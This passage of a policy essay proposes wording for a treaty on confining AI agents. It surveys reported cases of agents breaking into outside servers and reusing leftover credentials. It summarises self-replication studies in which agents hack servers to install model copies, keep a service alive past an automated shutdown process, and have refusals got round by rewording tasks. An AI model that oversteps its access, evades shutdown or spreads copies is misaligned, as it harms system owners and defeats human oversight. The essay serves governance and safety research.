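| A user tells an agent to get a figure "somehow", and it logs in with a password it found | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Covered, because nobody approved the login |
| An intelligence agency lawfully, under its own country's law, sends an agent into a foreign ministry | Not covered | Covered, if the ministry's authority is what counts | Arguably not covered | Not covered |

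Whether an action is "unintended" or "without explicit human approval" depends on people on the agent's side. A government could comply with either wording by approving every intrusion in advance, and an agent would violate it by making a helpful correction that nobody had thought to ask for. Both wordings suit a developer that wants to keep control of its own agents, but they give the owner of the other computer no say.

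A definition that uses the word "unauthorised" classifies actions correctly only if it specifies whose authority it means. Even careful writers leave this open. AISI, for example, warned of agents that "take unintended action beyond their authorised scope". Both adjectives refer to what the people running the test wanted, which is separate from what GitHub wanted.

"Without right" has the advantage of long use. According to the Council of Europe, its meaning depends on context, and the right can come from a law, a court, a contract or the owner's consent. That breadth suits criminal codes because it protects ordinary business practice and security testers hired by the owner. But the convention leaves each party to decide how to apply such exemptions, and states may narrow the offence, for example to cases where someone broke through a security measure. Two rival states could therefore adopt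 the same words and still disagree about whether a foreign agent with a stolen password had committed an offence.

The clearest wording would specify whose permission is needed. An action could breach the treaty if it changes an outside system "without the permission of that system's owner", with rules for when the owner has given or refused permission. This would cover the cases of the competitor's server, the found password and the ministry, but not the helpful correction. The shopping site case would depend on whether the site's owner had blocked the agent or written to its operator.

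### Whether computer-crime law is enough

Breaking into a computer is already a crime in many countries, so some of this may look unnecessary. The Budapest Convention requires its parties to outlaw illegal access and interference with data and systems. Its drafters avoided naming particular technologies so that the offences would apply to later ones. It also set up a 24-hour network of national contacts through which the parties help one another with investigations. For the hotel, an intrusion by an agent is much like any other. A new treaty might even do harm if it encouraged people to see an agent's break-ins as technical faults rather than crimes.

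This argument is right about deliberate misuse. A thief who sends an agent to steal a database is as guilty as one who writes a virus, and prosecutors don't need a new definition of confinement to argue that.

It is much weaker when nobody wanted the intrusion. Every offence in the convention requires the offender to have acted "intentionally", and the Council of Europe leaves the exact meaning of that word to national law. The CFAA's rule on illegal access also requires intention. If an agent is a tool and not a person, as the Ninth Circuit held for the purposes of that law, a human must have had the intention. OpenAI's staff intended a test, not an attack on Hugging Face, and nobody had asked the agent in Australia's Medicare statistics service to hack anything.

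Prosecutors could still argue that staff who let agents continue after a warning accepted what was likely to follow, though countries differ on whether that amounts to intention. They could also use the Ninth Circuit's view that the user does the accessing. But that would blame users who made innocent requests, and the court was worried about exposing users to criminal charges. It relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The developer, which is best placed to prevent the intrusion, may be the hardest to convict. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that the decision could give AI developers some protection.

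A victim might still be able to sue for negligence without proving that anyone intended the damage. That could work well enough between two American companies, but a government would be less willing to rely on a private lawsuit in its rival's courts.

Criminal law also deals mainly with people and companies, whereas a treaty binds states. Even a perfectly drafted offence would leave the decision to prosecute with the government whose own company caused the problem. The treaty's definition should therefore have no mental element, so that a change outside *P* breaches action confinement whatever anyone intended. Each state can still require intention before it imprisons anyone.

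### Agents that a state sends

A state may want its AI agents to enter foreign systems. Intelligence agencies have hacked one another's governments for decades, and AI agents could let them do it faster and on a larger scale. The Council of Europe explains that the phrase "without right" does not cover what a party's government does under lawful authority, including to protect national security. A treaty that borrowed the phrase without comment would probably exempt every intrusion that a government had properly authorised under its own law, even if the drafters didn't intend it to.

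If the definition covers state operations, the rule is simple, because an intrusion is a breach when the foreign system's owner has not agreed to it. A government could not excuse a runaway agent by claiming that it was on official business. But the treaty would then ban spying with AI agents, and the states with the most capable agents would have the most to give up. Many states would refuse to sign. Others might sign and keep spying because they would expect each other to do the same. The ban would also leave human hackers free to carry out the same intrusions by hand. This would seem arbitrary to a ministry whose files they took, although the ban would at least limit the scale of the intrusions.

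Whether the definition covers state operations would matter even more if states built their agents to obey the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out a state's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. If the definition covered state operations, an intelligence agency's own agent would have to refuse to carry them out.

If the definition excludes state operations, more states could sign, and the treaty could focus on agents that nobody sent. But the victim of an intrusion cannot easily tell whether a state sent the agent. If a company lost control of an agent, its government could claim that the operation was authorised and therefore exempt. The government could also exempt the company's agents in advance by hiring it as a contractor. Even an agent with a real order may go well beyond it, for instance by spreading from one ministry's email to a hospital.

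As a middle option, the states could protect certain targets from everyone. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions agreed limits on agents that infiltrate designated national data networks or attack critical infrastructure. A short list, perhaps of power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems, would not require any state to give up spying altogether. Each state would have to tell its rival which networks it most wanted to protect, though the rival could probably guess these examples.

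For everything else, the treaty could exempt a state operation only if the state accepts responsibility for it. When a victim asks about an intrusion, the sending state would have to either acknowledge the agent as its own, confidentially if it prefers, or treat the intrusion as a breach, stop the agent and help repair the damage. Acknowledging the agent would damage diplomatic relations, and calling the intrusion a breach would end the operation. The exemption should cover only what someone actually ordered, so the agent that wandered into the hospital would be in breach whether or not the state acknowledged it. The wording of the exemption cannot stop a state from lying and denying any connection with the agent, but a state that admitted the agent was its own could no longer avoid responsibility by saying that nobody had meant it to be there.

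## Accounts, programs and copies that outlast the agent

The agent that booked the trip to Lyon opened a hotel account in the employee's name, with her consent and the hotel's. Suppose she leaves the company a year later and nobody runs the agent any more. The account still works and may still store the company card number. Every change the agent made was in the permitted set, *P*, at the time, so the agent broke no rule about single actions.

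A residual process is anything an agent started or acquired that can go on acting after someone stops the agent. Permission for an action can expire while its product remains, and actions that are harmless on their own can together create a residual process. For example, an agent may have permission to rent a server, to copy a program to it and to schedule programs. If it does all three, it leaves behind a program that can run every night for as long as the rent is paid. A workable definition of *P* would count whatever the agent's programs do later as the agent's own acts, but this helps only if somebody can tell which programs are the agent's and who has to remove them.

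### Six things an agent can leave behind

An account or credential does nothing by itself, but another agent can use it to continue where the last one stopped. Agents at OpenAI used leftover signing keys this way, and agents in the British tests used leftover accounts. Switching off a model leaves its passwords valid until the service that issued them cancels them.

A simple scheduled program can act without any model. The bicycle shop's agent might leave a script on a rented server that checks the directory every night and restores the shop's address if anyone has changed it. This is useful until the shop moves again, after which the script undoes the volunteers' corrections. The script would keep running even if the AI developer went out of business.

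A more capable program could send each new customer review to the developer's model and post whatever reply comes back. The developer can stop this by refusing the requests, but ending the original agent's session is not enough, because the same model is still serving other customers. The developer has to find the account that the program uses or stop running the model for everyone. Even then, the program stays on its machine and may keep sending requests. The program that OpenAI's agents installed on Hugging Face's servers similarly depended on outside instructions.

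If the agent had written the program to call a different company's model, the agent's developer would have no such switch. The other company could refuse the program's requests, but they would look like those of an ordinary paying customer, and the company might be based in the rival state.

Instructions for other agents are harder to remove because those agents may keep their own copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on four models spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents saved what they learned in six forms, including log files, Python code and the "SOUL" file that holds an agent's core instructions. The more capable models rewrote their SOUL files more readily, while agents that started with strict safety instructions mostly left theirs alone. If Moltbook's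 owners deleted a post, anything an agent had already saved from it in its own files would remain.

The saved material did no measurable harm. When Liu and colleagues gave all four models a SOUL file that one agent had rewritten, fewer attacks that hid instructions in web pages succeeded. The success rate against the weakest model dropped from 53% to 33%. The researchers attributed the improvement to the many posts about security on the forum. A forum full of worse advice might have had the opposite effect, but they did not test that.

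The last type is a full copy of the agent with its own weights, which needs nothing from the original once it is running.

| What remains | Does it end if the developer stops running the original model? | Who could remove it | Does a rule about weights alone cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account or credential | No | The service that issued it | No |
| Scheduled program | No | Whoever controls the machine | No |
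| Program that calls the developer's model | It gets no more instructions but stays in place | Whoever controls the machine; the developer can refuse its requests | No |
| Program that calls another company's model | No | Whoever controls the machine; the other company can refuse its requests | No |
| Instructions for other agents | No | The site's owner, and the operator of every agent that saved them | No |
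| Full copy with its own weights | No | Whoever controls each machine that holds a copy | Yes, unless the weights are public |

### Definitions of self-replication

Existing definitions of self-replication focus on full copies. The first version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025) defines self-replication as an agent deploying "a complete, functional replica of itself" on other machines or clusters without human supervision. The agent must do this by copying its model weights, application code and runtime environment (the supporting software that the code needs to run). Liu and colleagues kept this definition word for word in February 2026.

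This definition leaves out the other five types in the table. A program that calls the developer's model may have the same application code and runtime environment as the original agent, but the weights stay where they were. The definition also leaves out copies that an agent makes under human supervision, much as the scientists' red line on copying allows copying that a human approves and assists. This exclusion may suit a laboratory measuring how far agents act on their own, but in a treaty it would let a government avoid the rule by assigning someone to supervise the copying.

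The laboratory's own test is broader than its definition. In 2025 it asked agents to keep an online service responsive under heavy load, without mentioning copying, and ran each model ten times. Open models ran on graphics chips in a commercial cloud. Closed models, such as Claude and GPT-4o, answered through an outside connection, and the machines running their agents had no graphics chips. When those agents started "replicas", they were starting more copies of the connecting software, which contained no model weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in every run and scored 100% for replication, though none of those runs met the laboratory's definition.

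Many engineers would want an agent to start more copies of a busy service, so how often a model makes copies against instructions is a better measure of risk here than how often it makes copies at all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never started more copies than the task needed, and it started none when the instructions forbade it to use the cluster's resources. One version of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, still made copies in 90% of runs after the same instruction.

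In the laboratory's second test, the agent had to keep its service available while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. Liu and colleagues counted the task as complete only if the agent created a separate deployment that the process would not shut down. Most models failed, usually because they kept adding copies where the process was removing them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 70% of runs with its extended reasoning turned off. This should worry a treaty drafter more than the first test, since the new deployment survived an attempt to shut the service down. But Claude's weights had not moved, so a treaty that adopted the laboratory's definition would not cover this case.

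RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Stickland and colleagues built at AISI, divides the ability to replicate into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing a copy on other computers and keeping it running for a long time. The first and last parts have no equivalent in the Shanghai definition. They cover the money, accounts and access that a copy needs, but not an account that an agent keeps for some other purpose. One of the tasks also checks whether a copy can make further copies. AISI was careful not to claim that a model that passed every task separately could carry out the whole sequence.

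The Shanghai definition is more precise, and AISI's list is more complete. A treaty could use either to define self-replication, as long as it has another term for everything else an agent leaves running.

### Open weights and a developer's own weights

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence in May. They told agents to break into a server and install on it a working copy of a model, its harness and the original prompt. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Models whose weights are public copied themselves. Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights were on their developers' systems, so the researchers gave them a Qwen model to install instead.

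| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Successes in runs where it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Older models did much worse. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6% of runs, and GPT-5 in none. Some success rates are much lower when runs with refusals are included. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7% of the total, and GPT-5.4's rate falls to 15%. But Qwen's refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task differently.

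In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, and the copies went on to Finland and then India. The researchers gave a single prompt at the start and did not intervene until they stopped the third copy. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The conditions were easy. Each target had one simple flaw and none of the defences a real company would normally have. The agents knew which server to attack, and every target had chips powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding such servers on the real internet is probably the main obstacle. The researchers had also told the agents to copy themselves, so the study tested whether they could do it, not whether they were inclined to. They cite an AISI report from December 2025 that found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although success rates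 had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

A closed model that tried to copy itself would first have to take its weights from its developer, whose security standards are largely meant to prevent that. Weight confinement is a useful promise for closed models because it blocks a step the agent cannot skip. When an agent copies an open model, the weights are already public. In some of the successful runs, the agents downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first machine. The target server still has an intruder's program on it, so execution confinement and action confinement have both failed.

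The hardest case for existing definitions is Opus 4.6's installation of Qwen. Opus did not copy itself, so this was not self-replication in the Shanghai sense. It also did not breach weight confinement, because its own weights stayed with Anthropic and Qwen's were already public. Yet it left a working agent on a server it had broken into, and Anthropic could not have stopped that agent by switching off Claude. For a capable closed model, installing an open-weight model to continue its work might be far easier than stealing its own weights, though the resulting agent would be less capable.

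Cheap hardware could make copies harder to find. Zhou and Freeman (2026), two Anthropic researchers, tested small models on household devices such as television boxes in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. GLM-5.2, a larger open model, and stronger models could complete the whole replication process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to do the same by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Such copies might take days to double in number, but nobody could shut them all off from one central point.

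Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the tests left out some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that critics also object that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. If they are right about where the model ran, the experiments did not meet the Shanghai definition of self-replication. The distinction would matter less to the owner of the television box, because a program controlled by a model elsewhere is also a residual process.

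### The same system, a new one or a tool

A treaty that covers residual processes has to connect each one to somebody. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how difficult this can be with a story set in 2030. The Claude app offers to improve a user's slow home internet, and the user taps "Yes". Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT-7 and sends out a group of small Qwen agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because the user's network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The Qwen agents no longer exist. The logs show that something calling itself a build of Claude approved the connection, but nobody admits to having run it.

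The three scholars ask how many AI actors the story contains. The Claudes could be one agent, because they began as identical copies, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. The Qwens could be agents too, or just appendages of the others. The scholars distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out separate AI agents with lasting, coherent goals. They argue that the law will need both, because humans often cannot predict or supervise what their agents do, and a penalty can deter an AI only if it falls on the right one.

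A treaty binds states, so it needs little more than thin identity. Two governments do not have to agree on whether there was one Claude or eighteen if the same government is responsible for all of them. They do need some vocabulary, which the terms "agent" and "harness" supply. The script that restores the shop's address is a tool, because the agent decided everything the script would do when writing it. A program that queries a model for its next action and then carries it out is an agent, whichever company runs the model. Copies that an agent starts for one task can count as part of the same system if they end with the task. If a copy keeps running afterwards, the treaty should treat it as a new agent for which somebody is still responsible.

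Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs. Each of its acts would carry a digital certificate, and the AI in charge could pass limited permissions to the AIs below it. This would work well for contracts, since the other side could refuse to deal with an agent that had no certificate, but a break-in does the same damage whether or not the agent has one.

In a November proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) address copies more directly. They would require every AI agent to be listed in a public registry and linked to a legally responsible person or organisation before it first acts. Each copy would get its own "child" entry, with a set limit on its permissions. Other registered systems would refuse to deal with an unregistered copy. If the authorities withdrew an agent's permission, every copy in the group would lose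 it too.

A family tree of this kind would answer the FBI's question quickly if everyone had registered. It would help less against a copy spreading between badly secured servers whose owners don't check a registry. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could trace copies made before registration began, and they have not yet run the simulation meant to compare versions of the scheme. Their registry also covers only some residual processes. They define an agent as something that uses AI to choose and take actions, so neither the nightly script nor the hotel account would have an entry.

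### Descent and control

A treaty could connect residual processes to a party by tracing them back to the original agent. The state that answers for that agent would also answer for everything the agent started or acquired, everything those things started or acquired, and so on.

Alternatively, the treaty could base responsibility on continuing control. A state would then answer for a process only while someone for whom the state is responsible can direct or stop the process.

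Both rules give the right answer for the seventeen Claudes while they are at work. They give different answers for a copy that has spread to servers in a third country and no longer takes orders from anyone. The original state is still responsible for that copy under the descent rule, but nobody is under the control rule. The control rule is therefore a poor basis for a promise of confinement, because a developer could end its government's responsibility by throwing away the password.

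The descent rule gives the wrong result for ordinary products. Suppose the bicycle shop asks an agent to write a program that takes repair bookings, then uses it for ten years. Under that rule, the program is still the agent's, and the developer's government is answerable for every mistaken booking. Under the control rule, the program correctly counts as the shop's.

Descent also needs to depend on what started a process rather than where its weights came from. Opus 4.6, an American company's model, installed Qwen, whose weights came from a Chinese company. If the rule followed the weights, China would be responsible for a copy that no one in China had launched, and any state could shift blame to a rival by having its own agents install the rival's open models.

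Both rules are hard to apply to instructions for other agents. The message belongs on the list because the agent posted it. The later actions of an agent that reads it don't automatically belong there, because that reader has its own operator, who could have made it ignore the message. The treaty could apply the same rule to other agents as to people. If the first agent set out to get the reader to do something, the result would count as the first agent's act, and otherwise it would count only as the reader's.

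The two rules work better together. Descent should be the default, and it should end only when a named person or organisation that is entitled to control the process, and able to stop it, knowingly accepts it. The booking program would pass to the shop on delivery. The nightly script would remain the agent's if nobody had told the owner about it, and so would anything on a server that the agent had broken into. The new holder would have to be under the jurisdiction of a treaty member. Otherwise, a developer could hand its unwanted processes to a shell company elsewhere.

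If a criminal took over a program that an agent had left on a stranger's server, nobody would have accepted the program in this sense. The original state would still have to help remove it, even though the criminal was to blame for the new use. That is demanding, but the criminal could take over the program only because the agent had left it there.

Whoever controls the system should then do the removing. OpenAI could delete the administrator accounts in its own package store, but it had no right to log in to Hugging Face's servers and delete the program its agents had installed there. A developer that sent a second agent to clean up after the first without the owner's permission would breach action confinement again. The state responsible for the process should therefore have to make sure that the machine's owner learns about the program and gets whatever is needed to find and remove it,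 including any passwords the agent set.

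## Whether the duty should cover precautions or results

A government can accept responsibility for everything its agents leave running and still argue that it did not break the treaty, because its developers were as careful as anyone could expect. That argument can succeed if the treaty requires precautions, but not if it requires a particular result.

A duty to take stated precautions would list measures, such as cutting off the internet during hacking tests. A developer would breach it by skipping any listed measure, even if nothing went wrong, and would comply by taking them all, whatever its agents did. A duty of reasonable care would require whatever a competent and careful developer would do in the circumstances. A duty of result would forbid the outcome itself, in this case a change to an outside system without its owner's permission. International lawyers usually call the first two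 obligations of conduct and the third an obligation of result.

The attack on Hugging Face would be judged differently under each kind of duty. OpenAI would have met a rule that required only sandboxes with no direct internet connection, because it ran its agents in them. Under a duty of care, lawyers would argue about the decision on 27 June to let a suspicious run continue. Under a duty of result, the break-in was a breach, and Hugging Face could prove much of this from its own records. OpenAI holds most of the evidence for the other two duties, which matters a great deal if the accuser is a rival government.

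### Radioactive debris across a border

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 contains a duty of result. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could still test underground, but not if an explosion "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the testing state, according to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*. The clause does not mention precautions, such as the depth of the shaft or the quality of the plug.

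*On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a memoir by a participant in later talks, recounts that underground testing continued intensively. Some explosions "vented", meaning that radioactive gas and particles escaped through the ground and drifted away. The parties then found they had not agreed how much debris was too much.

American officials disagreed about this. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted to use nuclear explosions for digging, perhaps for a new canal across Central America, and its experiments would throw up some debris. Johnson's 1964 *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs* set out the AEC's argument that debris was not "present" if its concentration was small compared with the limits in accepted health guides. The US arms control agency replied that the word in the treaty was "present", with no exception for small amounts.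 It also worried that other countries would doubt American good faith if they detected the debris.

The question mattered in practice because a small American test called Pike had vented that March. Officials had no evidence that anyone abroad had detected its debris, or that Mexico was equipped to measure it, but they could not rule out that some had crossed the border. Australia's Department of External Affairs recorded in its account of talks with American officials that there was no agreed interpretation of what level of fallout counted as debris. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the quantity of debris was still one of the central problems in March 1969, when the Soviet ambassador asked whether a plan to blast out a harbour in Australia was consistent with the treaty.

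The governments also disagreed about which events the rule covered. In January 1965, a Soviet underground test vented, and the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced that the United States had asked the Soviet Union for information, although the amounts measured were too small to expose anyone measurably. Within days the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained about an American experiment in which engineers had deliberately run a reactor until it destroyed itself. The Americans said this was a safety test and nothing like a nuclear explosion, but Dobrynin pointed out that American newspapers had called it a nuclear explosion. He also suggested, according to the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, that both events might have been accidents, but the treaty has no exception for accidents.

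By the 1970s the argument was about precautions and results, and the Americans were inconsistent at first. In March 1974 they complained of ventings "year after year" but drew attention to "the importance of due precautions", according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 57208 From the Department of State to the Embassies*. The Soviet Union replied that it was taking the necessary measures. The following January the Americans complained about two more tests and added that, in their experience, proper precautions could keep debris within the testing country's borders, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 12344 From the Department of State to the Embassy*. The Soviet Union again replied that it was taking measures.

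In June 1975, the Americans rejected this answer. They said they expected the Soviet Union not only to take measures but to "succeed in fulfilling these requirements", as the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 133038 From the Department of State to the Embassy* records. By then they had complained about 19 Soviet explosions. But in April 1976 the Soviet Union answered complaints about three more in the same way, saying that it had created and observed all the conditions needed to keep radioactive particles inside its territory and so could not agree that there had been a violation.

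The Soviet note, which is in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 92577 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, also used different words for radioactive material. It described the treaty as a ban on causing radioactive "fallout" abroad and denied that Soviet tests could have spread "particles". When it accused the United States of two ventings, it said that Soviet monitors had detected "products". The treaty's English and Russian texts are equally authentic, and "fallout" suggests material that has reached the ground, while "debris" can still be in the air. A treaty on agents would face the same risk with words such as "access" and "change".

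The parties handled these disputes mainly by keeping them quiet. The two superpowers had a tacit "gentleman's agreement" not to publicise ventings, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). In December 1975, American diplomats called the latest ventings "inconsistent with" the treaty rather than directly accusing Moscow of a violation.

Canada was similarly restrained after Baneberry, an American test that opened a crack in the Nevada desert in December 1970. Keeny (1971), in *Memorandum From the Assistant Director of the Science and Technology Bureau*, reported that the Canadians had detected debris but did not intend to protest formally or to regard the event as a violation. The AEC stopped testing in Nevada while it looked for the cause. The United States was less restrained in 1987, when the State Department publicly said that a Soviet test had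 violated the treaty, though it withheld its measurements to protect its intelligence methods, according to Papers Past's *Soviet N-test attacked*.

The duty of result let the United States check Soviet compliance by collecting debris outside Soviet territory, without asking to see a test site. It may also have improved engineering. Containment techniques improved once the treaty restricted venting, according to a 1989 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in an archive kept by ICAAD. American tests still leaked by accident, but most of the leaks were detectable only within the test site. A treaty on agents could give developers a similar reason to invest in confinement, while leaving them to find the best method.

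The comparison is weaker when it comes to evidence of a breach. Fresh radioactive debris has few innocent explanations, and American monitors could connect it with an explosion on a particular date. An agent's forbidden requests can look the same as its permitted ones, so even a perfect record of the traffic would not be enough to identify a breach unless it included whether the owner had agreed.

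Another difference is that the nuclear powers set off explosions one at a time, whereas agents take an enormous number of actions every day, some of which will be mistakes. The states should therefore set their threshold for minor cases before the first serious incident, because afterwards each government will have its own case to defend, just as the AEC had its digging programme to defend.

A later agreement limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons was less strict. The two superpowers allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year because nobody could predict a weapon's yield exactly, according to ICAAD's copy of the same 1989 report. A similar allowance could suit agents if it counted faults rather than actions. One configuration error can send a thousand copies of an agent to the wrong server in an afternoon, and treating that as a thousand separate failures would make little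 sense.

### Contained use of modified organisms

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a treaty on moving genetically modified organisms between countries, combines precautions and results in its definition of "contained use". The term means an operation within a "facility, installation or other physical structure" involving organisms controlled by "specific measures" that "effectively limit their contact with, and their impact on ...".

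The definition of contained use requires a place and precautions. The word "effectively" adds a test of results, so a laboratory whose filters do not work fails the definition even though it has measures in place. The test is modest because the measures need only "limit" contact and impact, and the definition does not say by how much. They must limit both, however, so an organism's escape counts against them even if it does no harm.

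Some negotiators wanted to require physical barriers, while others thought chemical or biological ones could be enough. A biological barrier is a weakness in the organism itself, such as an inability to survive outside the laboratory. IUCN, a conservation body, concluded in its guide to the protocol that the definition leaves national laws some flexibility but gives no clear guidance on making them consistent. Norway and Switzerland, for example, accept chemical and biological barriers only in combination with physical ones. The Philippines requires a physical facility "intended to limit" contact. This tests the facility's purpose, although officials must also inspect and approve it.

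The definition matters because organisms destined for contained use are exempt from the protocol's procedure for getting the importing country's agreement in advance, provided that the use meets that country's standards. This gives exporters a reason to describe a use as contained. According to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Transit and Contained Use*, a compliance committee examined what governments were reporting as contained use, and the parties then reminded one another that a "confined field trial" that does not meet the definition is a release into the environment. Likewise, the label "sandboxed" should not count as evidence that a test is confined. The developer should have to show that the sandbox limits what the agent can do.

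The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009), which covers genetically modified micro-organisms, is much more specific. Laboratories assess each activity and put it in one of four classes, and tables in an annex list the minimum measures for each class. The last column below shows what similar classes for agents might contain.

| Class and risk | Control of airborne droplets | Airlock | Permission to begin | Possible equivalent for agents |
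|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none or negligible | Not required | Not required | None, once the authority knows about the premises | An agent that edits its user's own files, with no internet connection |
| 2: low | Minimise spread | Not required | Notification, with a wait of up to 45 days at premises new to this class | An agent that books travel through approved tools |
| 3: moderate | Prevent spread | Optional | Written consent | An agent with a shell and an open internet connection |
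| 4: high | Prevent spread | Required | Written consent | A hacking test with the misuse filters switched off |

All three kinds of duty appear in the directive. The airlock is a stated precaution. Laboratories must also keep exposure "to the lowest reasonably practicable level", which is a duty of care. For airborne droplets, the requirement changes from "minimise" in class 2 to "prevent" in class 3, so the duty for more dangerous activities is closer to a duty of result. A laboratory that is unsure which class applies must use the stricter measures unless the authority agrees that there is enough evidence for weaker ones. This would also be a good rule for a new AI model whose abilities nobody has measured well.

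A laboratory that has an accident is not automatically in breach, but it must immediately report what escaped, how much, and how it has responded. Its government must alert any other member state that could be affected. This arrangement is worth copying because a strict duty of result gives people a reason to conceal accidents.

A treaty on agents could use each duty for a different purpose. The duty of result would determine whether a state had breached the treaty. If an agent changed an outside system without permission, its state would have to stop it, tell the owner and help repair the damage, however careful the developer had been. Stated precautions would apply beforehand, so that an inspector could find a fault before it harmed anyone. Reasonable care would affect only the further consequences of a breach, such as whether the other state could suspend its own obligations. An accident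 should not end the agreement if the developer took every precaution and reported it within hours.

The biggest weakness in the comparison with biology is that organisms do not receive instructions, whereas a differently worded request can change how dangerous an agent is. An agent's risk depends on its task, its tools and whatever it finds while working, so a class 2 agent could belong in class 3 as soon as it comes across a stranger's password. A developer would have to classify the most dangerous thing the agent's setup allows, not just the assigned task.

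Laboratories can also aim to avoid contact altogether, but an agent that works on the internet contacts outside systems all day, and the operators of those systems usually want it to. For action confinement, therefore, only the protocol's limit on impact is much use. The limit on contact is more useful for execution confinement, since a developer can decide which machines run its agent's code.

### The control on intrusion software

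A list of precautions or banned techniques can also cover too much. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty states that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology and control their export under their own laws. In December 2013 the states added items related to "intrusion software", largely because companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments.

The states defined intrusion software by its technique. It must avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, and it must also either extract or alter data or make a program run instructions from outside. The states controlled products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

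This definition fit spyware, but it also fit much of the daily work of computer security. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a short program that defeats a protection and runs outside instructions. Explaining that proof in detail to a manufacturer abroad could count as exporting technology and need a licence, as could an urgent exchange between colleagues in two countries during an attack. In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the control. Security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the department dropped that version, and the United States went back to renegotiate the control.

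In December 2017 the states made three main changes. They exempted technology that people exchange to report and fix flaws or to respond to an attack. They replaced the words about operating and communicating with intrusion software with the narrower "command and control". They also exempted tools that only deliver software updates, if the receiving system's owner or administrator has authorised the update and the result is not intrusion software or a tool for controlling it.

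A treaty that banned agents from scanning networks, testing passwords or running attack code would repeat the mistake of 2013, because defenders do all of these things. The exemption for updates is a better model because it depends on permission from whoever is responsible for the receiving computer. The exemption for reporting flaws depends on purpose, which is safe enough for a conversation between experts. In a rule about actions, though, it could excuse an agent that broke into a hospital to look for a flaw it meant to report.

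Export controls also depend on someone being able to apply for a licence before sending a product or an explanation across a border. An agent can write its attack code after it has reached the target, so there may be no such transfer to license.

The correction took four years because all the member states had to agree to it. The EU directive avoids some of this delay by letting the European Commission, with a committee of national representatives, update the technical annexes. A treaty on agents could likewise put the duty of result in its main text and the list of precautions in an annex that a technical body can change. The states would need to limit that power, or a majority on the body could gradually change the terms the states had agreed to.

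### Agents that follow the treaty themselves

The most ambitious precaution would be to have the agent check its own actions against the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests one way this could work with current models, which write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose the agent booking the trip to Lyon finds the other company's login for the cheaper hotel rate. Before using it, the agent would identify the treaty clause that might apply and consider the plausible readings. If the text was unclear, it could consult other rules of international law or the rulings of an arbitration body. It would then estimate how likely using the login was to breach the treaty, and refuse if the risk exceeded an agreed level.

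The proposal is meant to let two governments rely on each other's agents with fewer intrusive inspections. It would also deal with agents that are loyal but lawless, which break a treaty without orders to help their government. Human officials sometimes refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press or worry about prison. Agents have less reason to do any of this, and *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

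Models can probably read a treaty well enough for many purposes. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading student competition in international law. The judges gave them average to superior scores but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. Slowly reviewing every click would be expensive, so the proposal would have agents reserve such review for doubtful cases, much as people consult a lawyer only when they are unsure. The agent would need to recognise which cases are doubtful.

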